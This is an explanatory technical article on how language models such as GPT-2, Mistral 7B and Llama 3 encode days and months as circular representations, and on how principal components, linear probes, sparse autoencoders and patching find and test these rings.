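# Linear Probes and Sparse Autoencoder Features for Circular Representations in Language Models

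## How a model can hold a cyclic quantity, and the tools for finding it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. To predict well, it has to keep track of what the text is about, including cyclic quantities such as days of the week, months of the year and hours on a clock. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* that two openly available models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, arrange days and months in calendar order around a circle within the long lists of numbers they compute for each word.

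Researchers can look for such a ring with principal component analysis, a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder. These methods return slightly different objects, and they differ in how well experimenters can use them to change the day the model acts on. In 2026, researchers began to dispute whether positions between the days mean anything and whether the model does its calendar arithmetic on the ring at all.

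### From a prompt to an answer

Take the prompt "Two days from Monday is". The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Here one can think of five tokens, one per word. Each token has an entry in a large table, and the entry is a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out, both parts add to the vector and never replace it:

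vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that one model of the common Llama design has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. In that model, five tokens would produce 160 activations after the table lookup, and the experimenter has to work out which of them hold the day, and where among the 4,096 numbers.

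After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in the prompt "Two days from Monday is", the activation at "Monday" can draw on "Two days from" but not on "is". Only the activation at the last token can draw on the whole prompt, and the model's prediction comes from that activation. If the model gets the sum right, "Wednesday" has the highest score of the seven days. Experimenters who alter an activation often report the logit difference, which is the score of one candidate answer minus the score of another, because it registers a shift even when the top answer stays the same.

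### Three ways to store seven days

The simplest scheme places the days of the week along one direction in activation space, with Monday at 0, Tuesday at 1 and so on up to Sunday at 6. Adding two days then means moving two units along the line. But Sunday ends up six units from Monday, although the two days are neighbours, and three days after Saturday comes out at 8, so the model has to subtract 7 to get Tuesday.

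A model could also give each day its own direction, at right angles to the other six. Engineers call this a one-hot code. It identifies the day perfectly but doesn't encode the order of the days. If each direction has length 1, every pair of days is 1.41 apart, so Monday is as far from Tuesday as it is from Thursday. Arithmetic then needs something like a lookup table with 49 entries, one for each combination of a day and a number of days from one to seven.

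The ring takes two dimensions. Number the days a = 0 to 6 and give each the circle coordinates (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7):

| Day | a | Angle | cos 2πa/7 | sin 2πa/7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 4 | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
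| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Starting from a different day only rotates the circle. Neighbours, including Sunday and Monday, are now 0.87 apart, days two apart are at 1.56, and days three apart are at 1.95. Adding b days is a rotation by b × 360/7 degrees, so the wrap at the end of the week needs no special rule. For example, Saturday plus three days is 257.1° + 154.3° = 411.4°, which is the same angle as 51.4°, Tuesday. Months work the same way with steps of 30 degrees. Small networks trained only on this kind of wrap-around addition compute on circles, which is one reason to expect large models to do the same.

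The table has seven points, and its coordinates don't define what a point at 25 degrees would represent. In practice, researchers average the activations over many prompts about Monday to get one centroid, do the same for the other six days, and draw a curve through the seven centroids. As Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Spokes, not a Ring*, the parts of the curve between the days are interpolated. They may or may not correspond to anything in the model.

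### Whether a ring counts as linear

Much of the work on model internals rests on the linear representation hypothesis. As stated in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, that adding this direction to an activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept, and that the length of the activation's projection onto the direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. The intuition goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The phrase caught on very recently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using it in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

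The hypothesis has a strong version, in which all concepts that a network uses are directions, and a weak version, in which some are. Lee and colleagues list the circular representations of days and months among the counterexamples to the strong version. They criticize the weak version because anyone can defend it against a counterexample by replying that it doesn't cover that concept.

In the first version of their paper, Engels and colleagues took the hypothesis to mean that every representation is a one-dimensional line, and offered the rings as evidence against it. This argument works only if a ring is more than two separate one-dimensional representations. They therefore defined a representation as reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into statistically independent parts, as with the latitude and longitude of place names, or into parts that never occur together, as with a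 one-hot code for the language of a text. The ring for the seven days doesn't split into independent parts because its coordinates constrain each other. For example, if the first coordinate is −0.90, the second can only be 0.43 or −0.43. The second kind of split also fits badly, because neither coordinate is zero for six of the seven days. Engels and colleagues treat reducibility as a matter of degree because real activations are noisy.

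Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, replied in a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He conceded that Anthropic's earlier definition had conflated two claims, that concepts are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The second claim requires that representations of different concepts combine by addition, and that scaling a representation makes its concept stronger or weaker. A ring can meet both requirements. It lies in a plane, and a vector in that plane can be added to whatever else the activation holds. Each day on the ring is the end of a ray from zero, and moving back along the ray weakens the representation of that day. Engels and colleagues describe something similar in the rings they recovered with sparse autoencoders, where an extra "intensity" direction makes the shape closer to a cone than a circle.

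Olah cares most about whether representations add and scale. He thinks most existing methods would need only small changes if some concepts took several dimensions, but the field would be "back to the drawing board" if representations failed to add and scale. The published version of the MIT paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), has a new, narrower title, and its abstract refers only to "one-dimensional representations" instead of naming the linear representation hypothesis. This narrower wording seems right, because a ring lies in a flat subspace but not on any single line, so linear tools can find it if they look for two directions at once.

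It is less certain whether the ring refutes even the one-dimensional claim. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that ordered circles of months can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs concepts that are each one-dimensional. This shows one way a ring could form, but not whether the rings in large models formed that way. To distinguish a true multidimensional representation from a bundle of single directions, Olah suggested checking whether the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. If it does, that favours a continuous ring.

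The superposition hypothesis explains why the ring has to be searched for. It holds that a model represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. A space of d dimensions has room for about e^(Cdδ²) directions of length 1 whose pairwise overlap stays below δ, where C is a constant. Engels and colleagues calculate that the guaranteed exponent falls to a quarter of its value if every concept takes up two dimensions, so they expect models to use a second dimension only for concepts that need one. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large models. For the days of the week, it implies that the day is unlikely to be stored in just two of the 4,096 numbers, because the plane can lie at any angle and other concepts overlap with it slightly.

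### The tools

Principal component analysis needs no labels. It subtracts the mean from a set of activations, finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to that one along which they vary most, and so on. The first few directions span the principal-component subspace, and a ring is often first seen in a plot of two of them. If the seven days instead had unrelated directions of equal strength, their variation would spread evenly over six dimensions, and no plane would stand out. The method's weakness is that it ranks directions by variation alone, so differences in prompt length or topic can rank above differences in the day of the week.

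To train a linear probe, the experimenter takes activations h, each labelled with a known quantity, and fits a matrix W and an offset b so that Wh + b comes as close as possible to that quantity. The experimenter then checks the fit on prompts held back from the fitting. Lee and colleagues turn this into a definition: a model represents a quantity linearly, at a given layer and over a given set of texts, if some W and b bring the average error below a stated tolerance. For a cyclic quantity, the targets are coordinates on a circle. A probe can fit these targets by memorising the label for each word, which is a real risk when there are only seven words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task in which the experimenter gives words random labels. If the probe learns the random labels as easily as the real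 ones, its success on the real ones is little evidence about the concept.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also works without labels, and tries to break any activation whatever into parts. It is a small second network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes a strength for each of a very large number of units, setting negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength fᵢ by that unit's own direction dᵢ and adds everything up to rebuild the activation x:

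x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty, λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, which pushes most strengths to zero. Each unit, with its strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, is an SAE feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the original activations. The unexplained part, up to 35 percent, could in principle contain a faint ring. Because a feature's strength is never negative and its direction is fixed, a single feature can only represent points along a ray, so an SAE has to split a ring across several features.

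These three methods read. To interfere, experimenters use subspace patching, which overwrites one part of an activation and leaves the rest alone. Suppose the original prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and a second prompt has Friday in place of Monday. Let R be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the suspected day subspace. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the patched activation as

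h = h₀ + R(Rᵀh₁ − Rᵀh₀)

where h₀ comes from the Monday prompt and h₁ from the Friday prompt. Inside the subspace the activation now matches Friday; everywhere else it still matches Monday. The model runs on from there. If the subspace holds the day, and later layers take the day from it, the answer should move from Wednesday to Sunday. Engels and colleagues used a variant of this to test the ring in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

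In steering, the experimenter moves the activation towards a target in small steps, either straight along a direction or around the fitted ring, and records the output at every step. Because steering also tests the points between two days, which patching from one day to the other skips, it can show whether the answer changes gradually or abruptly.

### Why a readable quantity may go unused

An activation has thousands of dimensions, and much of what a probe can extract from it may be a by-product that no later layer uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested this on a task where the right answer is known, training tiny two-layer models to close nested brackets. A linear probe could read off the nesting depth, and its output had a correlation of about 0.67 with the true depth on the harder versions of the task.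 Yet deleting the probe's directions from the residual stream did not reduce the models' accuracy on those versions. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link cut it by 0.01. Further tests suggested that the depth information does help to set up the attention, but none of these effects could be inferred from the probe's score alone.

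Larger models also show a gap between what a probe can read and what editing can change. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 14B a linear map often recovers which category a word belongs under, but editing along the same directions only weakly changes the words the model predicts. Llama 3.1 8B did fairly well at both, so the gap varies from model to model. It also appears with SAE features. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a probe for true and false statements into SAE features and found that the features best aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

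GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a clear ring, but Engels and colleagues found that it answers only 8 of 49 weekday sums correctly, when random guessing would get 7. GPT-2 may use the ring for something else, but having the ring does not enable it to add days.

Three questions need separate answers. The first is whether a method has found a ring, part of a ring, or a ring imposed by the fitting procedure. The second is what an experimenter can change by intervening on that structure, which only patching or steering can show. The third is what the model itself computes with, which a successful patch does not show. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B has a ring of months at the month's own token, yet works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. In a model like that, overwriting August with October on the ring could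 change the answer by changing one of the numbers being added, even though the addition happens elsewhere.

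## Why days and months form a ring, and where principal components show it

In ordinary text, "January" appears more often near "February" and "December" than near "August". Two groups of researchers argued in 2026 that regularities like this are enough to produce a ring, even in a model that never has to add months together. Their argument uses a short piece of algebra, which is easiest to follow with the seven days of the week.

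### A worked example

Suppose the similarity of two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week. In a made-up example, it is 1 for a day and itself, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.2 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. In a seven-by-seven table of these similarities, Monday's row is 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, and every later row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. This kind of table is a circulant matrix.

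If these similarities are the inner products of seven activations, principal component analysis comes down to finding the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector here is a list of seven numbers, one per day, that the table multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue, and otherwise leaves alone. The eigenvectors of a circulant table are waves. To see why, take the list cos(2πka/7), which goes through k full cycles in a week, and multiply it by the table. Day a gets its own value, plus 0.5 times the values of its two neighbours, plus 0.2 times the values of the days two away, plus 0.1 times the values of the days three away. Since cos(x + y) + cos(x − y) = 2 cos x cos y, the two days at distance d always add up to 2 cos(2πkd/7) times day a's own value. The table therefore multiplies every day's value by the same factor:

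λₖ = 1 + 2 × [0.5 cos(2πk/7) + 0.2 cos(4πk/7) + 0.1 cos(6πk/7)]

For k = 1 this is 1.35. We can check this for Tuesday, whose own value is 0.62. The sum is 0.62 + 0.5 × (1.00 − 0.22) + 0.2 × (0.62 − 0.90) + 0.1 × (−0.22 − 0.90) = 0.84, which is 1.35 × 0.62.

The sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs, and each pair traces a circle. The flat list (k = 0) holds whatever all seven days have in common, and principal component analysis removes it by subtracting the mean. Three pairs remain:

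| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue of each wave | Share of the variation between days | Order of the days around the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 61.6% | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |
| 2 | 0.54 | 24.6% | Mon, Fri, Tue, Sat, Wed, Sun, Thu |
| 3 | 0.30 | 13.8% | Mon, Sat, Thu, Tue, Sun, Fri, Wed |

The largest eigenvalues come first, so a plot of the first two components shows the week in calendar order on a circle of radius √(2 × 1.35/7) = 0.62. Components three and four also show a circle, of radius 0.39, but each day is 103 degrees past the previous one, so a line connecting the days in order forms a seven-pointed star.

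### What makes seven points a ring

Finding three circles in seven centroids isn't a discovery about language models. One can write any seven centroids c₀ to c₆ exactly as

cₐ = mean + Σₖ [uₖ cos(2πka/7) + vₖ sin(2πka/7)], for k = 1, 2, 3

where uₖ and vₖ are vectors in activation space. The mean and the six other vectors make seven unknowns for seven centroids, so a solution always exists, even for random points. (Twelve months split into five pairs and one leftover wave that alternates from month to month.) Only the sizes of the pairs carry information. In a one-hot code, where each day has its own direction, every pair holds exactly a third of the variation. The 62% in the example is therefore a lot, but the baseline is 33%, not zero.

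A set of centroids is a ring if the once-around pair dominates and u₁ and v₁ are about equally long and roughly at right angles. The first condition isn't enough by itself. If the seven days lie on a straight line at positions 0 to 6, the once-around pair holds 66% of the variation, more than in the circular example, but u₁ and v₁ lie along the same direction, which flattens the circle into a segment. A circulant similarity table guarantees the second condition, and also the first if similarity falls off smoothly with distance.

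### From word counts to circles

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, looked for such a table in English Wikipedia. They worked first with word embeddings, a much simpler kind of language model that stores one fixed vector per word and learns only from which words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j together within a window of 16 words, with closer pairs counting for more, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the probabilities of the single words. Training then pushes the inner product of the two word vectors towards

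Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This quantity is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they do so three times as often, and it can't exceed 2.

For the months, M depends almost entirely on the time between them and falls roughly exponentially with distance. That makes the table of months circulant, and Karkada and colleagues prove that the embeddings must then trace out sines and cosines of the time of year. They also derive that, if the year runs from −1 to 1 and σ measures how slowly the similarity fades, the sine and cosine pair with n cycles per year has an amplitude of about √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)) when there are many points. The amplitude falls as n grows, so the pair with one cycle per year always comes first among the principal components. If the similarity fades almost at once, the first few pairs are nearly equal in size and no ring is visible. If it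 fades slowly, the variance of the first pair approaches four times that of the second.

The exponential curve doesn't fit the similarity of a month to itself. This doesn't change the order of the eigenvalues, because raising all the diagonal entries equally adds the same amount to each eigenvalue, but it does make the ring less prominent. In the seven-day example, raising the self-similarity from 1 to 2 would cut the ring's share from 62% to 45%.

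The prediction also holds in a modern language model, which is very different from a word embedding. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, prompts of the form "The month of the year is January" and took the activation at the month. The months formed the predicted loop. May was the exception, because it is also a verb. Its single word embedding represents both meanings, which puts it off the circle. In Gemma, May stays off the circle in every layer if the prompt is the bare word, but the distortion fades from layer to layer with the longer prompt. The theory does not explain this correction, because it covers only fixed word vectors.

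Karkada and colleagues removed the co-occurrence counts that seemed to produce the ring. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level, so that the months' own table contained only zeros, and built 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the full table of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs near "December" more than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Each month's position can be inferred from the words that occur near it, and zeroing 144 entries barely affects a pattern that runs through thousands of words. Ten well-chosen seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

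Their tests covered months, historical years and US states, so applying the result to days of the week is an inference. It's a reasonable one, but weekends probably break the symmetry somewhat, since people write about Saturday differently from Tuesday. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between the centroids of neighbouring days, whereas with perfect symmetry every gap would be 51.4 degrees.

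### Compression and usefulness

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* also traces the ring of months to word counts, but offers a different explanation for why a network copies them. In its experiment, each chunk of Wikipedia text becomes a list of 10,000 zeros and ones recording which common words occur in it. A small network compresses the list into fewer numbers, 1,000 in the run that shows the ring, and then reconstructs it. A purely linear network could do no better than to keep the top principal components of the data. The months' counts already form a circle in their top two components, so the compressed months would form one too. The network in the experiment also learned the circle, even though its output was nonlinear.

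Sharing directions between words normally causes errors because one word's signal leaks into another's, but here the leakage helps. "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" raises the network's estimate that "Christmas" is also in the text, which is usually correct. When all the months appear together, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. As the compressed list gets longer, the network has room to give each month its own direction, and the ring disappears. A penalty on large weights, common in language model training, favours the shared arrangement.

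A ring can also form with no such correlations in the data. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* gives the example of a network trained on modular addition, the wrap-around arithmetic of clocks, where every pair of numbers appears exactly once. The network represents the numbers by sines and cosines because it uses these functions to compute the answer. Keeping only the sine and cosine directions left its accuracy at 94%, and removing them cut it to 3%. The paper calls this value-coding, as opposed to presence-coding, where each direction only indicates whether a word or concept is present. The two kinds of ring can't be told apart from a plot alone.

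Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give an argument that doesn't use word counts. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the dates of the year and the number of days between them. They assume that the model assigns directions to values continuously and one to one, which forces a cyclic concept into a closed loop. They also assume that, for values close to each other, the cosine similarity of their directions (the inner product after scaling both to length 1) depends only on the distance between the values and falls as that distance grows. From these assumptions they prove that lengths along the loop are proportional to distances in the concept. In a test on 'text-embedding-large-3', an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors, distances between dates along the loop had a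 correlation of 0.97 with distances in the calendar. This worked only after they projected the vectors onto a few principal components, and they warn that their way of measuring along the loop is prone to short cuts.

None of this requires the loop to be flat, and the loops found in real models aren't. Modell and colleagues suggest that bending is useful because each layer begins by applying linear maps to its input. On a flat ring of seven days, a single linear readout with a threshold can pick out Friday to Sunday because they are next to each other, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days because no straight line divides them that way. If the seven points span six dimensions, the most that seven points can span, a linear readout can separate any group of days from the rest.

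The three explanations differ on when the ring should vanish. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the vectors have to reproduce the word counts, so the ring remains even if there are as many dimensions as words. In the compression experiment, extra dimensions destroy it. If the ring exists because it is useful, its shape should depend on what later layers need to read from it, regardless of the word counts. For months, the word-count explanation has the best evidence, because it predicts the relative sizes of the pairs of waves from measured text and accounts for the seasonal words. The bend alone doesn't help choose between the explanations, because the second pair of waves already produces one. The explanations are also compatible, since text statistics could create a ring that training then keeps because later layers use it. But if the statistics are enough to produce a ring, its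 existence is weak evidence that the model calculates with it.

### Where the ring sits among the components

In theory, the ring fills components one and two. In practice, it depends on which activations go into the analysis.

Engels and colleagues first saw their rings in partial reconstructions that used only the SAE features for days or months. In these reconstructions, the first principal component was "intensity", which turns the circle into a cone, and the ring usually lay in components two and three. A token that is strongly about Monday gives a longer vector than one that mentions it faintly. Because all these vectors share a common direction, their differences in length produce the largest variation. A plot of only the first two components therefore shows the cone from the side, and the reader may miss the ring.

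Modell and colleagues took the same kind of reconstructions from layer 8 of Mistral 7B, but first scaled every vector to length 1 to remove the intensity. The ring moved up to components one and two, and component three now showed the loop weaving up and down, which was not visible in the earlier flat plots. Karkada and colleagues see a similar saddle in the months and call it "Calendar Pringles", after the saddle-shaped crisps. In their theory, the third component comes from the second pair of waves, so the loop rises and falls twice a year.

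On prompts that pose a calendar sum, such as "Two days from Monday is", the top two principal components can show the ring without any scaling or SAE. Engels and colleagues show this at the day token in layer 30 of Mistral 7B and at the month token in layer 5 of Llama 3 8B. The ring is visible in many layers, but not all. Much of the other structure in these plots is linear and comes from the number word, which the model has already processed before it reaches "Monday".

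Such prompts differ only in the day and the number, so there is little other variation to push the ring out of the top principal components. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) likewise used templates that vary mainly in the concept of interest to show a cycle of days in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. A clean ring in a plot therefore reflects the design of the prompts as well as the model.

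### What the ranking leaves out

In the worked example, the two ring directions each have an eigenvalue of 1.35, and that variance alone determines their rank. If differences in the prompts' wording added a direction with an eigenvalue of 2, the ring would drop to components two and three. Gupta and colleagues saw this with prompts that gave a clock time as well as a day, where the first component mostly followed the hour. With several such differences, the ring can rank below the components that researchers usually plot.

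Tied eigenvalues cause a worse problem. If the wording direction also had an eigenvalue of 1.35, the same as the two ring directions, the analysis could return any three perpendicular directions in the three-dimensional space they span. Each component might then mix ring and wording, and no plot of two components would show a clean circle. Even without that tie, the two ring directions have equal eigenvalues, so the analysis determines their plane but not the rotation within it, and Monday can appear at any angle.

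Principal components also have no labels to show what they represent. The paper *ICLR* (2025), on how a prompt can rearrange a model's representations, describes prompts that put day names in an artificial order, so that each day has different neighbours from those in the calendar. The ring for the ordinary week stayed in components one and two, and a second ring, in the artificial order, appeared in components three and four. Both rings contain the same seven words. Their variances show which ring is larger, but identifying which order each ring follows requires already knowing the two orders.

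Activations can contain a ring that their top principal components don't show. At the last token of the calendar sums, Engels and colleagues found no obvious pattern for the answer day. They then fitted a regression that predicts the activation from the starting day and the number of days, with a separate term for each possible value, and subtracted the prediction. In layer 25 of Mistral 7B, the top two components of what remained showed a very clear circle of answer days. The circle had been hidden because the starting day and the number of days accounted for more of the variance.

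Averaging the activations from many prompts about each day into a centroid cancels differences in wording, provided that the prompts vary in the same way for every day. The seven centroids lie in at most six dimensions, and the wave formula gives the share of their variation that belongs to a ring. But the experimenter needs labels to sort the prompts by day before computing the centroids.

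## Fitting a linear probe to circle coordinates

An experimenter with labels can look for the ring directly, rather than taking the directions with the most variation and checking them for a circle. A linear probe finds the directions that best predict the circle coordinates, even if the activations vary little along them. Engels and colleagues call this a circular probe.

### How the probe works

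Their prompts read "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and seven durations give 49 prompts, and the version for months gives 144. At a given layer, the fit has three steps:

1. Record the activation x at the day token of every prompt.
2. Compute the top five principal components of these activations and reduce each activation to its five scores, z = Wx, where the rows of W are the components.
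3. Find the matrix P, with two rows and five columns, that minimises the sum over all prompts j of

‖Pzⱼ − (cos 2πaⱼ/7, sin 2πaⱼ/7)‖²

Here aⱼ is the number of the day in prompt j. For months, 12 replaces 7. The formula has no offset and doesn't need one if the experimenter first subtracts the mean activation, because the circle coordinates of the seven days also average to zero.

The second step helps prevent overfitting. With 4,096 numbers per activation, 49 activations are almost certainly linearly independent, so an unrestricted probe could match any 49 targets exactly, including random ones. After the reduction, the probe has only ten adjustable numbers.

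The probe multiplies a new activation by W and then by P to give two numbers, p₁ and p₂. The point (p₁, p₂) has angle atan2(p₂, p₁), the two-argument arctangent, and radius √(p₁² + p₂²). The predicted day is the one whose angle is closest to the point's angle.

Suppose there are only three components. The first varies with the number word and is unrelated to the day. The second equals 3 cos(2πa/7) and the third 2 sin(2πa/7), so the days form an oval. Least squares gives P the rows (0, 1/3, 0) and (0, 0, 1/2). An activation with scores (5, −0.6, 1.8) then becomes (−0.2, 0.9), which has a radius of 0.92 and an angle of 102.5 degrees, closest to Wednesday at 102.9 degrees. The ordinary arctangent of 0.9/(−0.2) would give −77.5 degrees, about halfway between Saturday and Sunday, because the quotient is the same whichever of the two numbers is negative.

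The probe ignored the first component even though it had the largest score, which is an advantage over using principal components alone. But the probe also turned an oval into a circle, so a round plot of its outputs is no evidence that the ring is round. Evenly spaced outputs are also no evidence that the days are evenly spaced on the ring, because a probe with targets exactly 51.4 degrees apart tends to even out the gaps. In the plane where Gupta and colleagues found the ring, 96% of the variance is between days, so an angle there identifies the day with little noise, but the gaps between neighbouring days are uneven.

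The radius is a rough measure of confidence. If an activation fits Monday and Thursday equally well, the output with the smallest expected error is halfway between their two points, at a radius of only 0.22. Its angle is 77 degrees, between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the angle means little when the radius is small. Uncertainty between Monday and Tuesday reduces the radius only to 0.90. The radius also shrinks when the day is weakly represented, and the probe's output doesn't distinguish this from uncertainty.

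Feucht and colleagues used the same method on Llama-3.1-8B and recovered the ring of starting days at the day's own token in all layers. At the last token, they could not reliably recover a ring of answer days until layers 22 to 25. Since the probe can fail, its successes are some evidence that a ring is present, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the probe would do by chance.

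### Why a good fit can be cheap

For the seven centroids alone, with their mean subtracted, each component assigns a score to each day, and the seven scores add up to zero. Lists of seven numbers that add up to zero form a six-dimensional space, because six of the numbers determine the seventh. The cosine and sine targets are also in this space. The probe's predictions are weighted sums of the five components' lists of scores, so they can cover all but one of the six dimensions.

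Let n be a list of length 1 in that missing direction, and let t be one of the targets, scaled to length 1. The best fit misses only the part of t that lies along n, so the share of the target that it explains is

R² = 1 − (n·t)²

If the five components are unrelated to the calendar, n points in a random direction. Its squared coordinates along six perpendicular axes, one of which is t, add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square is 1/6 on average. The expected R² is therefore 1 − 1/6 = 5/6, or 83%, even though the components contain no calendar ring.

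The same argument for k components and a cycle of m values gives k/(m − 1), as long as k is no larger than m − 1:

| Cycle | 2 components | 5 components | 6 components | 11 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 33% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 months | 18% | 45% | 55% | 100% |
| 24 hours | 9% | 22% | 26% | 48% |

With two components, the formula gives the 33% baseline for a one-hot code. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* applies the same reasoning to loss gradients. It compares the share of the gradients that falls in a concept's subspace with the share that a random subspace of the same size would capture.

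For the days, a random n gives an expected combined R² of 83% for cosine and sine, but the value is often higher. It exceeds 90% in 36% of cases and can't fall below 50%. At 83%, a typical day lands 0.41 from its target, while neighbouring targets are 0.87 apart. Many plots of these chance fits would look like a slightly squashed ring.

The calculation assumes that all five components differ between days. On the calendar prompts, some may vary with the number word instead. If two do, the probe has three useful components and the chance fit drops to 3/6. Scatter among prompts about the same day lowers the chance fit further. Still, a good fit for months is much better evidence than an equally good fit for days, and a good fit for hours would be even better.

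### Why new prompts don't settle it

Testing the probe on held-out prompts doesn't reveal a chance fit if every day occurs in the training set. The activation for a Monday prompt is c + e, where c is Monday's centroid and e is whatever the rest of the prompt adds. The probe's output is PWc + PWe. The first term is the same for every Monday prompt, so a probe fitted to map Monday to an arbitrary point will also map new Monday prompts close to that point if e is small. The test score will then be nearly as good as the training score, whatever order the experimenter put the days in.

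Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this kind of memorisation. If each word has a fixed random label, the best possible test score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest. When all seven days of the week occur in training, that ceiling is 100%. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that one can reach the ceiling without learning anything, by looking up each word's training label.

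New prompts do test whether the day can be read from a single activation, not just from averages. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), which examines how several kinds of language model represent the numbers 0 to 999, shows that a model's number vectors can contain a strong wave with period T even when a linear probe can't recover a number's remainder after division by T. Probes succeeded for the Transformer and the Gated DeltaNet but stayed at chance for the other architectures. The wave's strength depends only on how far apart the average vectors for different remainders are, so a probe can still fail if individual vectors vary a lot in the same directions. Similarly, the centroids for the days could form a ring even if a probe can't read the day from a single activation, and a poor score on new prompts would reveal this.

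### Checks that a memorising probe fails

A better test is to fit the probe on six days, using principal components computed from only those six, and see where it places the seventh. With an offset, five components are enough to match six centroids exactly in any order, so the training fit is uninformative and only the held-out day tests the probe.

Suppose the model uses a one-hot code and the experimenter leaves out Monday. Monday's centroid is equally far from the other six, so its projection onto their five components is their average, and the probe outputs the average of their six targets. The seven targets sum to zero, so that average is −1/6 times Monday's target. The probe therefore places Monday 180 degrees from its correct angle, at a radius of 0.17. With the similarities from the earlier worked example, the same calculation places Monday at the correct angle, at a radius of 0.56.

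Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, ran a test of this kind on six models. Their probe scores each candidate day by summing sine waves with learned frequencies, phases and amplitudes, so it can score a day that was missing from training. At its best, it identified 6 of 7 days and 11 of 12 months in every model, while an older probe with a looser structure identified 3 to 7 days and 5 to 10 months. The new probe's errors were always on the first item, Monday or January. When the researchers reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December, so they suspect the probe has trouble with the value zero, whichever day or month it stands for.

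This is good evidence that the models represent the days and months in a regular order, which memorised labels can't explain. It is weaker evidence that the order closes into a ring, because the probe's frequencies are fitted to the data and an open arc might pass the same test.

The experimenter can refit the probe for every cyclic order of the days and check where the calendar order ranks by fit. Seven days have 360 distinct cyclic orders, because the other six days can be arranged in 720 ways once Monday is fixed, and each arrangement describes the same circle as its reverse. If the components have nothing to do with the calendar, the calendar order has a 1 in 360 chance of ranking first. Twelve months have almost 20 million orders, so the experimenter would test a random sample of them.

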